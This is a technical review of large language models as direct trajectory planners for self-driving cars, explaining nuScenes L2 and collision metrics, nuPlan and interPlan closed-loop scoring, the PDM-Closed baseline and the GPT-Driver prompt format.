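# Language models as direct motion planners for self-driving cars: why untuned models fail, and what prompting and fine-tuning change

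## What a motion planner must produce, and how a language model can be asked for it

Motion planning is the part of a self-driving system that works out where the car should be over the next few seconds. It takes in a description of the surroundings, such as the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, and returns a short path with a time attached to each point. Engineers have long built planners from hand-written rules or numerical optimisation, or by training neural networks on recorded human driving. Since 2023, researchers have also tried large language models, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. The model receives the scene as text or images and writes the path as a list of coordinates.

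### From sensors to steering

*A Survey of Motion Planning and Control Techniques for Self-driving Urban Vehicles* (Paden, Čáp and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual arrangement as a hierarchy. Perception software turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into an estimate of the car's surroundings. A route planner picks the roads. A behaviour layer selects the current manoeuvre, such as staying in the lane, changing lane or turning right. The motion planner converts that manoeuvre into an exact path, and a feedback controller sets the steering, throttle and brake to keep the car on it.

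These layers are not always separate in practice. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, point out that a planner would ideally calculate behaviour and path together, since a lane change only makes sense if there is a drivable path into the gap. That calculation is slow, so most systems choose the behaviour first, using simple rules. Some companies have dropped the layers altogether. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing single networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands, so these networks need not contain a separate planner.

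Where there is a planner, its job has a compact form. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-Driver*, an early attempt to put a language model in this role, write it as

$$\mathcal{T} = F(\mathcal{O}, \mathcal{S}), \qquad \mathcal{T} = \{(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_t, y_t)\}.$$

The observations $\mathcal{O}$ hold the detected objects and their predicted movements. The state $\mathcal{S}$ covers the recent path, velocity and acceleration of the ego vehicle, the car the planner controls. Most planners also receive a map and a route. The output $\mathcal{T}$ is the trajectory, a series of timed positions called waypoints, measured in metres from the car's current position.

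In one of Mao and colleagues' examples, the car has to turn right, and its trajectory is six waypoints half a second apart. The first is (0.11, 1.14), meaning 11 centimetres to the right and 1.14 metres ahead, and the last is (5.49, 5.58). Only the spacing between waypoints indicates speed. It grows from about 1.1 to 1.9 metres, so the car accelerates from roughly 2.3 to 3.7 metres per second, even though the accompanying text describes the manoeuvre as a turn at constant speed.

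Newer systems plan further ahead, with waypoints closer together in time. The model in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) outputs 50 waypoints over 5 seconds, each with a heading. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes an Nvidia driving model, Alpamayo 1, that takes in the car's last 1.6 seconds of motion and returns 64 positions and headings over the next 6.4 seconds.

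In *Prediction Horizon Requirements for Automated Driving*, Muñoz Sánchez, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2024) simulated a car approaching a crossing pedestrian at 30 to 50 km/h to find how far ahead a planner needs to look. Looking 1.6 seconds ahead was enough to prevent collisions, 7 to 8 seconds gave the best travel time, and comfort kept improving up to 15 seconds. They gave the planner perfect predictions of the pedestrian's movement, so the figures are best read as a guide to how much looking further ahead helps when the forecast is right. Planners usually look 3 to 8 seconds ahead, which is more than the safety minimum in that one scenario but gives up some comfort.

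The car rarely drives a trajectory to its end. Other road users depart from their predicted paths, so the planner produces a new trajectory several times a second, and the controller runs faster still. On the research vehicle in *ZeloS* (2025), a planning cycle took about 38 milliseconds on average and a control cycle about 5. Large models have difficulty planning this often. *FlashDrive* (2026) reports that Alpamayo 1 takes 704 milliseconds per trajectory, which is fewer than one and a half plans a second, and cuts that to 155 milliseconds with a faster way of running the same model.

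### What makes a trajectory acceptable

*Design Space of Behaviour Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) lists safety, comfort, progress and energy efficiency as the requirements, within the limits of what the vehicle can physically do. In *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) turned a similar list into automatic checks for nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,282 hours of recorded driving. The car must not cause a collision, leave the drivable area or drive into a lane for oncoming traffic. It must also make progress, because otherwise a parked car would score very well. Failing any of these checks can reduce the score for a scene to zero, whereas speeding or harsh braking only lowers it.

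A list of coordinates most easily fails the requirement that a plan be drivable. A car cannot slide sideways into the next lane; it has to roll forward while it steers. Paden and colleagues model this with a simplified car of two wheels joined by a rigid link, whose wheels roll without slipping. Tyres and brakes set further limits. Small position errors can imply large accelerations, because acceleration depends on differences between neighbouring waypoints. If a car is travelling at constant speed and one waypoint is 10 centimetres too far forward, waypoints half a second apart imply a brief acceleration of 0.8 m/s², which a passenger would barely notice. With waypoints a tenth of a second apart, the same error implies 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity and more than the brakes of any ordinary car can produce.

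A controller can hide such faults. nuPlan accepts any sequence of positions and headings, feasible or not, and passes it to a controller that makes a simulated car follow it as closely as a car can. If the plan is infeasible, the simulated car therefore drives a feasible path that differs from the plan.

Conventional planners build the requirements into the calculation. In the version that Hu, Chang and Wang give, the planner searches for the control inputs $u_i$ (steering and acceleration at each step) that solve

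$$\min_{u} \; \Big[ J_N(x_N) + \sum_{i<N} J_i(x_i, u_i) \Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), \quad x_i \in \Omega_{\text{free}},$$

with upper and lower limits on both $x_i$ and $u_i$. Here $x_i$ is the state of the car at step $i$, and the cost $J$ penalises whatever the designer dislikes, such as jerky steering or slow progress. The function $f$ describes how a real car responds to its controls, and $\Omega_{\text{free}}$ is the space clear of obstacles. Any solution is drivable and collision-free, as far as the car model and the predictions are right. A language model that writes coordinates one fragment at a time has no $f$ and no $\Omega_{\text{free}}$. Its trajectory meets the constraints only if training has made such trajectories likely, or if some other program checks them afterwards. Many learned planners share this weakness.

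### Writing the path, choosing the behaviour, describing the scene

Language models enter driving systems in three quite different roles, and the phrase "LLM-based planner" can refer to more than one of them.

In the most ambitious role, the language model is a direct planner, meaning it outputs the trajectory itself and no other planner chooses or corrects the path. GPT-Driver works this way. Only this role tests whether a language model can turn a scene into motion, because in the other two roles a different component handles the geometry.

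A model can instead choose a behaviour, a high-level decision such as "follow lane" or "merge left", and leave the path to a conventional planner. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, built a planner in which a language model chooses the behaviour and a rule-based planner produces the path. In *LLM-ASSIST*, by Sharan, Pittaluga and colleagues (2024), the language model returns numerical settings instead of a named behaviour. The settings are for PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that won the 2023 nuPlan challenge: the distance from the lane centre, the fraction of the speed limit to aim for, and the time gap to the car in front. In a second variant, the model writes coordinates. Both variants use the language model only when PDM-Closed's own proposals score badly, so the whole system's score mostly reflects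 PDM-Closed's performance.

A language model's most modest role is to describe the scene. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes around it may be physically clear, so a purely geometric system could drive straight past. A model derived from Google's Gemini signals that something is wrong, and a separate module generates the trajectory. Waymo limits the model to this role because, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), such models reason well about a situation as a whole but cannot respond quickly enough to control a moving car, and their grasp of space is too weak without help from other components. A separate layer checks every trajectory before the car follows it.

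Some systems fall between these roles. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe one, DriveVLM, in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*. Its language model writes a few coarse waypoints, and a conventional planner refines them into a path. The language model outputs coordinates, but it is not a direct planner, since the conventional planner can correct the language model's mistakes.

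### Untuned, prompted and trained models

The same model can behave very differently depending on how its developers prepared it before the test, and the terms for this preparation are less precise than they seem.

A zero-shot or untuned model is used as released, with no further training on driving trajectories, and its prompt contains instructions and a scene but no solved examples. In-context learning adds a few example scenes with good trajectories to the prompt and leaves the model's weights (the numbers set during training) unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the released model further on driving data, typically thousands of scenes paired with what a human driver did next.

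Chain-of-thought prompting, which can be used with or without fine-tuning, tells the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. For driving, Mao and colleagues have the model name the objects that matter, work out when and where each could affect the car, then choose a behaviour and convert it into waypoints. The written steps make the output easier to inspect, but the waypoints may not follow from them, as the "constant speed" turn suggests.

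A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input, so the designer does not have to describe the scene in words. However, a planner needs distances in metres, and an image does not provide these directly. *From Foundation VLM to Versatile Driving VLM* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) identifies precise depth as the main thing that general VLMs lack for driving.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a VLM trained to output driving actions or trajectories. Hu, Liu and colleagues write it as $\mathbf{a} = H(F(\mathbf{x}))$, where $F$ is the VLM, $\mathbf{x}$ its inputs and $H$ the part that produces the action. $H$ can be the model's ordinary text output, with the coordinates written as text, or a trajectory head, an attached module that outputs the waypoints as numerical values. The trajectory head in *Qwen-Drive-1.0* has about 1.1 billion parameters, in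 addition to the VLM's 4 billion or so. A VLA with a trajectory head still counts as a direct planner, but its success is weaker evidence of what a language model can do by writing text.

"Zero-shot" needs the most care, because authors use it both for untuned models and for trained planners tested in new settings. *SteerVLA* (2026) uses it in the first sense, for an off-the-shelf Gemini model prompted to state a driving behaviour in at most 20 words. Hallgarten and colleagues use it in the second sense, for planners trained on nuPlan's recorded driving and then tested on altered scenes without further training. In *DriveZero* (2026), it means that the planner was not fine-tuned for the test simulator, though it had already trained on about 100,000 driving scenarios. *Less is More* (2025) applies it to a VLM fine-tuned on one driving dataset and tested on others, recorded with different vehicles.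 Because the last three don't test whether an untuned model can plan, a reader who compares "zero-shot" scores across papers may be comparing a model trained to drive with one that was not.

A model that is zero-shot even in the strict sense may still have been trained on images of roads. Developers of general models now train them on spatial tasks. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a pretraining dataset of images with three-dimensional boxes around objects, drawn from several sensors and sources, along with training on which actions are feasible in a scene. Driving datasets have similar labels. An untuned model from 2025 may therefore have had more relevant training than one from 2023, but outsiders usually cannot tell how much.

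### Why researchers tried it

The case for language models rests on rare situations, which other planners handle poorly. Rule-based planners handle ordinary traffic well, but nobody can write a rule for everything that happens on a road. PDM-Closed, though successful, was designed without the ability to change lanes. Learned planners don't need hand-written rules, but they have too few examples of rare events to learn from. A planner should train on events like a child running into the street, but Hallgarten and colleagues note that recording one on purpose would be dangerous and unethical. A learned planner's small mistakes also compound, taking the car into positions that no human driver in the training data occupied.

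Many of these rare situations look easy to a person. In one of Hallgarten and colleagues' test scenes, two crashed cars block the lane. A planner that tracks boxes and speeds represents them as two stationary vehicles that may be about to move off. A human driver sees a collision, understands that neither car will move, and drives around them. Mao and colleagues argue that rule-based and learned planners both lack this common sense, and that language models might supply it because they have learned a great deal about the world from text.

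The argument is plausible, but it supports the modest roles at least as well as the ambitious one. A language model's ability to predict that the crashed cars will not move is a reason to have it flag the accident or choose "go round", but it doesn't show that the model can place six waypoints past the wreck without hitting it. Mao and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was still an open question whether language models could reason about numbers precisely enough to produce the coordinates.

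## Choosing a test that shows whether the car can drive

Open-loop evaluation compares a planned trajectory with what a human driver did in the same recorded scene, and nothing in the scene responds to the plan. In closed-loop evaluation, the planner drives a simulated car, so each action changes the situation it faces next. Many results for language-model planners come from open-loop tests, which are easy to run and repeat but are poor evidence of driving skill. Someone building a direct planner can use them to check that training is working, but needs a closed-loop score to support a claim that the planner can drive.

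### L2 error and collision rate on nuScenes

The usual open-loop dataset is nuScenes, a set of 1,000 short driving scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore and annotated every half-second. The planner outputs six waypoints covering three seconds. The L2 error is the straight-line distance, in metres, between a planned waypoint and where the human-driven car was at that moment.

There are two conventions for turning six distances into one number. They take their names from ST-P3 and UniAD, two planners that work from camera images and whose published code does the sum differently. If $d_i$ is the average distance at waypoint $i$, then the error at $k$ seconds, as *ActiveAD* (2024) explains, is

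$$L_k^{\text{ST-P3}} = \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{i=1}^{2k} d_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad L_k^{\text{UniAD}} = d_{2k}.$$

The ST-P3 version averages over all the waypoints up to $k$ seconds, while the UniAD version uses only the waypoint at $k$ seconds. The main figure in both is the mean of the values at one, two and three seconds.

Mao and colleagues report that GPT-Driver's error for the same trajectories is 0.44 m by the ST-P3 convention and 0.84 m by the UniAD convention. Their figures imply errors of roughly 0.13, 0.27, 0.46, 0.74, 1.08 and 1.52 m at the six waypoints. The ST-P3 number is lower because the early waypoints, where the errors are smallest, count in all three of its averages (over 1, 2 and 3 seconds). This gives the first waypoint five and a half times the weight of the last.

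Mixing the conventions can reverse a comparison. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists UniAD's error as 0.69 m under the ST-P3 convention and 1.03 m under UniAD's own. GPT-Driver is more accurate than UniAD under both, but it would look worse in a table that put its UniAD-convention error of 0.84 m beside UniAD's 0.69 m. Both conventions are still in use. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (Afsharrad, Abedsoltan and colleagues, 2026) reports errors of 0.355 m and 0.730 m for the same fine-tuned language model, depending on the convention. When a paper doesn't name its convention, readers can often identify it from a familiar planner in the same table. For example, an error of 1.03 m for UniAD points to the UniAD convention.

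The other standard measure is the open-loop collision rate. Researchers place a box the size of the car at each planned waypoint and check whether it overlaps the recorded position of another road user. GPT-Driver's rate is 0.17% or 0.44%, again depending on the convention. For collisions, the two codes also differ in what they count as an obstacle. According to *ActiveAD*, UniAD's includes only vehicles, while ST-P3's includes pedestrians too.

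The collision check is crude in other ways. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, found that the code draws obstacles on a grid of half-metre squares, which makes them slightly too big, so about 2% of the human drivers' trajectories register as collisions although nobody crashed. The differences between planners are also tiny. Zhai and colleagues point out that the gap between collision rates of 0.19% and 0.14% is two or three cases out of 4,819.

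### Why a low L2 error proves little

Zhai and colleagues also built a planner that receives no images and no list of objects. It is a small neural network with 21 input numbers: the car's positions and headings over the last two seconds, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its L2 error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, a planner that processes images from all around the car.

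One objection is that the past positions could reveal part of the answer, because they come from a human driver who was already reacting to the scene. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, therefore removed them and gave their model, Ego-MLP, only the car's current motion and the command. Its error was still only 0.35 m, about the same as VAD's 0.37 m and lower than UniAD's 0.46 m, even though they gave both planners the same information about the car's motion. Continuing straight ahead at the current speed gave an error of 0.83 m.

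These figures match the ST-P3 convention, so the comparable figure for GPT-Driver is 0.44 m. Using its other figure, 0.84 m, would make it look no better than driving straight ahead. GPT-Driver is thus less accurate than Ego-MLP, which has no information about other road users. GPT-Driver's prompt contains the same motion data and command that Ego-MLP uses, plus the past positions, so its L2 error is no evidence that it used the objects listed in the prompt. It may have used them, but a different test is needed to show that.

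These results are mainly due to the data. Li and colleagues found that the car is driving straight in 73.9% of nuScenes, and in such scenes its current speed and direction nearly determine where it will be three seconds later. Feeding VAD blank images raised its error only from 0.37 to 0.46 m. The command also helps, because it is derived from the car's recorded future movement. Zhai and colleagues explain that the command is "turn left" if the car moves more than two metres to the left within the next three seconds.

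L2 error would still be a limited measure of driving on a better dataset. A plan half a metre from the human's path gets the same error whether the deviation takes the car onto empty road or into a cyclist. A sensible plan to overtake gets a large error if the recorded driver chose to wait.

Li and colleagues measured how often planned trajectories cross the edge of the road, which the usual metrics miss. Ego-MLP, which had the lower L2 error, did so in 2.93% of cases, compared with 1.59% for UniAD. They also tested an optional step in UniAD that nudges the finished trajectory away from other vehicles. It cut the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51%, which would look like an improvement on its own, but raised the rate of crossing the road edge from 1.72% to 7.83%.

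### Good forecasters can be bad drivers

L2 error could still be a rough but usable guide if planners that drive better tend to have lower errors. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* by running the same planners in open-loop and closed-loop tests on nuPlan. The open-loop score runs from 0 to 100 and falls as the planned positions and headings depart from the human driver's over the next eight seconds. The closed-loop column below comes from simulations in which other traffic repeats its recorded movements.

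| Planner | How it works | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned; receives only the lane centre line and the car's own motion | 86 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 |

PDM-Open was the best at forecasting the human driver's path but the worst at driving. In one scene, it matches the human's path closely at first, but after half a second of simulation it begins to extrapolate its own small errors, and it eventually leaves the road. An open-loop test can't reveal this failure because each new test case starts from where the human driver was. IDM picks a different lane from the human, so it scores badly in the open-loop test even though it drives safely.

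The ranking covers only six planners, and an eight-second forecast penalizes a different choice of lane more than nuScenes' three-second forecast would. But Dauner and colleagues have stronger evidence that an open-loop score can improve a lot with no change in the driving. They added a learned correction to PDM-Closed that changes only the waypoints more than two seconds ahead. The simulated car's controller ignores those waypoints, so the car drives as before. The open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84, while the closed-loop score stayed at 93.

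Dauner and colleagues suggest limiting open-loop tests to about two seconds and not using them as the main measure of planning. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also treats open-loop scores as supplementary. Afsharrad and colleagues still report only open-loop results and leave closed-loop simulation to future work.

### How nuPlan scores a drive

nuPlan is the most useful closed-loop test for a planner that reads text, because it supplies the scene as object positions, speeds and a detailed map. These are almost free of perception errors, so a bad score reflects planning and not eyesight. According to nuPlan's documentation (2023), a scene lasts up to 15 seconds, and the planner produces a new trajectory ten times per simulated second. In the official competition it had one second of computing time for each, which would rule out a language model that takes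 several seconds to write its answer. Researchers running their own simulations can wait.

The score for a scene is a product of penalty factors multiplied by a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \Big(\prod_{m} p_m\Big) \times \frac{5\,q_{\text{TTC}} + 5\,q_{\text{progress}} + 4\,q_{\text{speed}} + 2\,q_{\text{comfort}}}{16}.$$

Every term lies between 0 and 1, and papers usually multiply the result by 100. Karnchanachari and colleagues list the weights. Dauner and colleagues describe how to set each term in their *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023):

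| Term | Role | Value |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | Penalty factor | 0 for hitting a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian; 0.5 for an object such as a traffic cone; otherwise 1 |
| Drivable area | Penalty factor | 0 if the car leaves it; otherwise 1 |
| Driving direction | Penalty factor | 0 after more than 6 m against the traffic; 0.5 after more than 2 m; otherwise 1 |
| Making progress | Penalty factor | 0 if the car covers less than 20% of the human driver's progress; otherwise 1 |
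| Time to collision (TTC) | Weight 5 | 1 if it always stays above 0.95 seconds; otherwise 0 |
| Progress | Weight 5 | Progress along the route as a fraction of the human driver's, up to 1 |
| Speed limit | Weight 4 | Falls with the size and duration of any speeding |
| Comfort | Weight 2 | 1 if acceleration, jerk and similar quantities all stay within fixed limits; otherwise 0 |

Time to collision is how long it would take the car to hit something if everyone kept their current speed and direction. A collision is the planner's fault if the car hits something stationary or runs into a moving road user with its front. Side impacts count as the planner's fault only at an intersection or when the car is straddling lanes. The planner isn't penalized when another vehicle hits the car from behind.

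Suppose the human driver covered 100 metres in a scene and the planner covers 80, so its progress is 0.8. It speeds briefly, for a speed term of 0.95, and brakes hard enough to fail the comfort check. Time to collision never drops below 1.4 seconds, and no penalty applies. The score is

$$\frac{5(1) + 5(0.8) + 4(0.95) + 2(0)}{16} = \frac{12.8}{16} = 0.80,$$

or 80 out of 100. If time to collision had dipped to 0.9 seconds, the score would have been 49. If the car had instead driven three metres along a lane for oncoming traffic, the penalty factor of 0.5 would have cut it to 40. Hitting a pedestrian would have made it zero, however smooth the rest of the drive.

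A planner's overall score is an average over many scenes, so it can hide crashes. A planner that drives perfectly in four scenes out of five and crashes in the fifth averages 80, the same as one that is slow and a little rough but scores 80 in every scene. The separate collision and drivable-area figures therefore deserve as much attention as the total.

### Traffic that reacts and traffic that doesn't

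nuPlan has two closed-loop versions. In non-reactive simulation, all other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does. In reactive simulation, other vehicles slow down for the car in front, while pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording. Karnchanachari and colleagues left them that way because their behaviour is hard to model.

Neither version is very realistic. Replayed vehicles can be far too aggressive, since a driver who had a clear road in the recording will carry on even if the planner's car is now in the way. The reactive vehicles keep strictly to the centre of their lanes, and Dauner and colleagues find them too passive. Hallgarten and colleagues report that these vehicles ignore cars in the next lane even where the two lanes are about to merge. In both versions, objects can appear abruptly if the planner's car gets ahead of where the human driver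 was, because the recording contains only what the original car could detect.

The human drivers' own trajectories score 94 when replayed in non-reactive traffic but only 80 in reactive traffic, probably because a recording cannot respond when the cars around it start behaving differently. A planner that scores 92 in reactive traffic has therefore beaten the recording of a human driver, but this does not show that it drives better than a human. The two versions of the test have different weaknesses, so a planner that does well in both is more convincing than one tested in only one.

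### PDM-Closed, the planner to beat

PDM-Closed builds on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 for following the car in front. The same formula controls nuPlan's reactive vehicles, and on its own it is the IDM planner in the table of scores above. It sets the car's acceleration to

$$a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2, \qquad \text{where} \quad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

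Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the gap to the car in front, and $\Delta v$ the rate at which the gap is closing. The desired gap $s^*$ consists of a minimum distance $s_0$, a time gap $T$ and an allowance for closing speed. The constants $a$ and $b$ are the maximum acceleration and a deceleration setting, and $\delta$ controls how sharply the car stops accelerating near its target speed. On an empty road the last term is zero and the car speeds up until it reaches $v_0$.

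PDM-Closed uses $s_0 = 1$ m, $T = 1.5$ s, $a = 1.5$ m/s², $b = 3$ m/s² and $\delta = 10$. If a car with a target speed of 15 m/s is doing 10 m/s, 20 metres behind another car also doing 10 m/s, its desired gap is 16 metres and it accelerates gently, at about 0.5 m/s². If the car in front is doing only 5 m/s, the desired gap grows to nearly 28 metres and the car behind brakes at about 1.4 m/s².

The formula controls only speed, so PDM-Closed adds a search around it. At every planning step, it goes through the following stages:

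1. It searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route and extracts their centre line.
2. It forecasts the movement of nearby road users by assuming that each keeps its current speed and direction. Red lights count as stationary obstacles.
3. It generates 15 proposals by combining three sideways positions (on the centre line, or a metre to either side) with five target speeds (20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the speed limit). IDM sets the acceleration in each.
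4. It simulates each proposal for four seconds, using the same controller and car model as nuPlan.
5. It scores the results with a close copy of nuPlan's own formula and picks the best. If even that one is likely to crash within two seconds, it makes an emergency stop instead.

Sharan and colleagues measured scores of 92.51 in non-reactive traffic and 91.79 in reactive traffic on Val14, a standard set of about 1,100 nuPlan scenes of 14 types. Dauner and colleagues found that the search accounts for most of the advantage over plain IDM, which scores 76 and 77 in the same two settings. Removing the forecasts lowered the reactive score from 92 to 86, and removing the sideways positions lowered it to 89.

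When Sharan and colleagues raised the number of proposals from 15 to 8,505, the non-reactive score fell to 77.78. The car made more progress, but the share of scenes with a safe time to collision dropped from 93% to 63%. They suspect the constant-speed forecasts are the cause. With thousands of options, the planner is more likely to find one that looks good only because the forecast is wrong.

PDM-Closed is a demanding but slightly unfair baseline for a language model. It plans with a copy of the benchmark's scoring formula and an exact model of the simulated car, while a language model that writes coordinates from a scene description has neither. Part of any gap between their scores therefore comes from PDM-Closed's close fit to this particular benchmark. An untuned model that scores far below plain IDM has a more basic problem, since IDM also lacks the scoring formula and cannot even steer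 around a parked car.

### interPlan: when following the lane is not enough

A planner that cannot change lanes gets a nearly perfect score on Val14, which suggests that few of the scenes require a lane change. Hallgarten and colleagues examined the 51 scenes in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 28 of them the simulator was at fault: the car started too close to an obstacle or off the road, an object suddenly appeared, or another vehicle drove unsafely, for example by running a red light. A difference of about a point between the top planners may therefore have little to do with how well they drive.

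Their alternative, interPlan, consists of 80 altered nuPlan scenes, ten of each of eight types. In five types, the planner has to get past a construction site, pass an accident, avoid a pedestrian who steps into the road, edge around a parked vehicle, or overtake one by using the oncoming lane. The other three require lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic, where some drivers make room early and others react only once the car has fully entered their lane.

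Hallgarten and colleagues changed the scoring to match. Completed lane changes count towards the weighted average, and a car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero for the scene. They also switched off the penalty for driving against the traffic in the accident and overtaking scenes, because the car has to enter the oncoming lane there.

PDM-Closed fell from 92 on Val14 to 42 on interPlan, which was still the best result among the conventional planners. It scored 74 at edging around parked vehicles, where a one-metre offset is often enough, but 18 at construction sites, 9 at overtaking and 0 at accidents. Even the 42 overstates how well it drives, because it scored 62 in each of the three lane-change types without ever reaching the required lane. It earned those points by driving safely and comfortably in the wrong lane, and those scenes contribute more than half its total.

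interPlan is the more relevant test for language models because it contains the rare situations that motivated their use. Hallgarten and colleagues also ran language-model planners on it. But it has only ten scenes of each type, so one lucky or unlucky scene can move the score for that type by ten points.

### Tests for planners that use cameras

nuPlan's simulation works with boxes and maps, which doesn't suit a vision-language model that plans from images. Such a planner needs pictures that change as the car moves. One solution is to generate them in a simulator such as CARLA, an open-source program with computer-drawn towns and traffic. Bench2Drive, which Jia, Yang and colleagues released in 2024, uses CARLA to test planners on 220 short routes. Each route contains one of 44 types of situation, such as a vehicle cutting in or an obstacle in the lane.

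Bench2Drive's two main metrics are the driving score and the success rate. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a penalty factor for each collision or traffic violation and averaged over the routes. The success rate is the share of routes that the planner finishes in time with no collisions or violations. The success rate is stricter, because a planner that hits a car and still reaches the end of the route keeps part of its driving score for that route but doesn't get a success. A planner with a high driving score and a low success rate is finishing routes late or with collisions or violations. The benchmark's weakness is that its world is synthetic, so the graphics or the scripted traffic can raise or lower a model's results.

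NAVSIM is a compromise that keeps real camera images. The planner sees a recorded scene and produces one trajectory. A simulated car then follows it for four seconds, while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The planner gets no new images and cannot revise its plan. NAVSIM's documentation gives the score as

$$\text{PDMS} = p_{\text{collision}} \times p_{\text{drivable area}} \times \frac{5\,q_{\text{TTC}} + 5\,q_{\text{progress}} + 2\,q_{\text{comfort}}}{12}.$$

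NAVSIM's scoring is a clear improvement on L2 error, because a safe plan can score well even if the human driver did something else, and a plan that runs off the road scores zero. But NAVSIM still tests only single plans. The slow drift that put PDM-Open off the road in nuPlan builds up over repeated planning, so a NAVSIM test ends before it can happen.

The second version of NAVSIM uses an extended score, EPDMS. The Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics* lists the added criteria, which include obeying traffic lights, driving in the right direction and keeping to the lane. EPDMS also doesn't penalize a failure if the human driver did the same thing in that scene. The original code handled this exception wrongly, so *Not All History Helps* (2026) separates scores from before and after the correction. EPDMS results, like L2 errors, are comparable only if the same version of the code produced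 them.

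## Writing the scene as text and checking the trajectory that comes back

A language model plans from a text description of the scene, and a program must convert its answer from text into positions. Either conversion can introduce errors that look like bad driving, so researchers should check both before interpreting a score. GPT-Driver is a useful example because Mao and colleagues published the full prompt, an expected answer and the code for both. Their model, GPT-3.5, is long out of date, but the method is still in use. The planner in *OpenDriveVLA* (2025) works from camera images, but it also writes its waypoints as text tokens and converts them back into numbers.

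### GPT-Driver's prompt and the expected answer

The first part of the prompt is the same for every scene. It asks for a safe trajectory of six waypoints, half a second apart, and sets up the coordinates: the car is at (0, 0), the y-axis runs the way the car is facing, and the x-axis is perpendicular to it. The second part describes the scene. In the paper's printed example, it contains this information:

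| Item | Values |
|---|---|
| Animal | Now (−1.93, 7.00); in three seconds (−2.31, 10.89) |
| Car | Now (−8.67, 0.12); in three seconds (−8.50, −0.08) |
| Adult | Now (−1.21, 6.78); in three seconds (−1.29, 10.48) |
| Ego state | Velocity (0.00, 1.46); angular velocity 0.00; acceleration (0.01, −0.15) |
| Past path, every half-second | 6.74, then 4.73, 3.07 and 1.46 m behind the car, never more than 3 cm to one side |
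| Goal | RIGHT |

The adult and the animal, perhaps someone walking a dog, are about seven metres ahead and slightly to the left, moving away at walking pace. The other car is almost stationary.

The expected answer first lists the notable objects, the adult and the animal, along with the prediction that both will be inside the car's safety zone after one second. It then gives an action, "turn right with a constant speed", and ends with the six waypoints.

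This answer is a training target that Mao and colleagues assembled with code they have released, not a model's output. The code first extends the car's current motion for three seconds, as if nothing were in the way. It labels an object notable if the object would then be less than three metres in front of the car and within a metre of its sides. The waypoints are the human driver's recorded path, and the stated action is derived from that path. Ending up more than four metres to one side counts as a turn, and two to four metres usually counts as a lane change, whether or not the road has lanes.

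Even in the training data, the waypoints do not follow from the written reasoning. The adult and the animal are notable because a car going straight would approach them, but the driver turned right.

### What the text leaves out

The prompt contains no lanes, road edges, traffic lights or speed limits. Mao and colleagues mention maps only as a possible improvement. The model must infer the shape of the turn from the word "RIGHT" and a past path that is almost straight.

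The prompt describes each object as a point with a class name. The code uses object sizes to pick the notable objects for the training target but leaves the sizes out of the prompt, so the model has to learn to pick them without all the information the choice depends on. The prompt also omits each object's positions between now and three seconds from now, so a pedestrian who waits and then hurries across looks the same as one who walks steadily.

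More seriously, the code drops every object more than 20 metres away, ahead or to the side. A self-driving car at 50 km/h covers 42 metres in three seconds, so it can drive well beyond the area the prompt describes within one plan. The code also applies this filter to future positions, so it omits a car 10 metres ahead travelling at 5 m/s because that car will be 25 metres away in three seconds.

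In its comparison with UniAD, the paper gives the model UniAD's detections and its predictions of where other road users will go. Anyone who runs the released test script unchanged instead gives the model the annotated objects and their actual future movements.

The velocity of 1.46 is given without a unit. It is in metres per half-second, not the metres per second most readers would assume. The past path shows that the car covered 1.46 metres in the last half-second, so its speed is 2.92 m/s. The code confirms this, since it halves the recorded velocity before printing it. The acceleration also uses half-seconds. Its value of −0.15 is the difference between the last two steps, 1.46 and 1.61 metres, and corresponds to −0.6 m/s². A longer version of the instructions, left in the code as a comment, gives these units. The version in use omits them and doesn't specify which side is positive on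 the x-axis.

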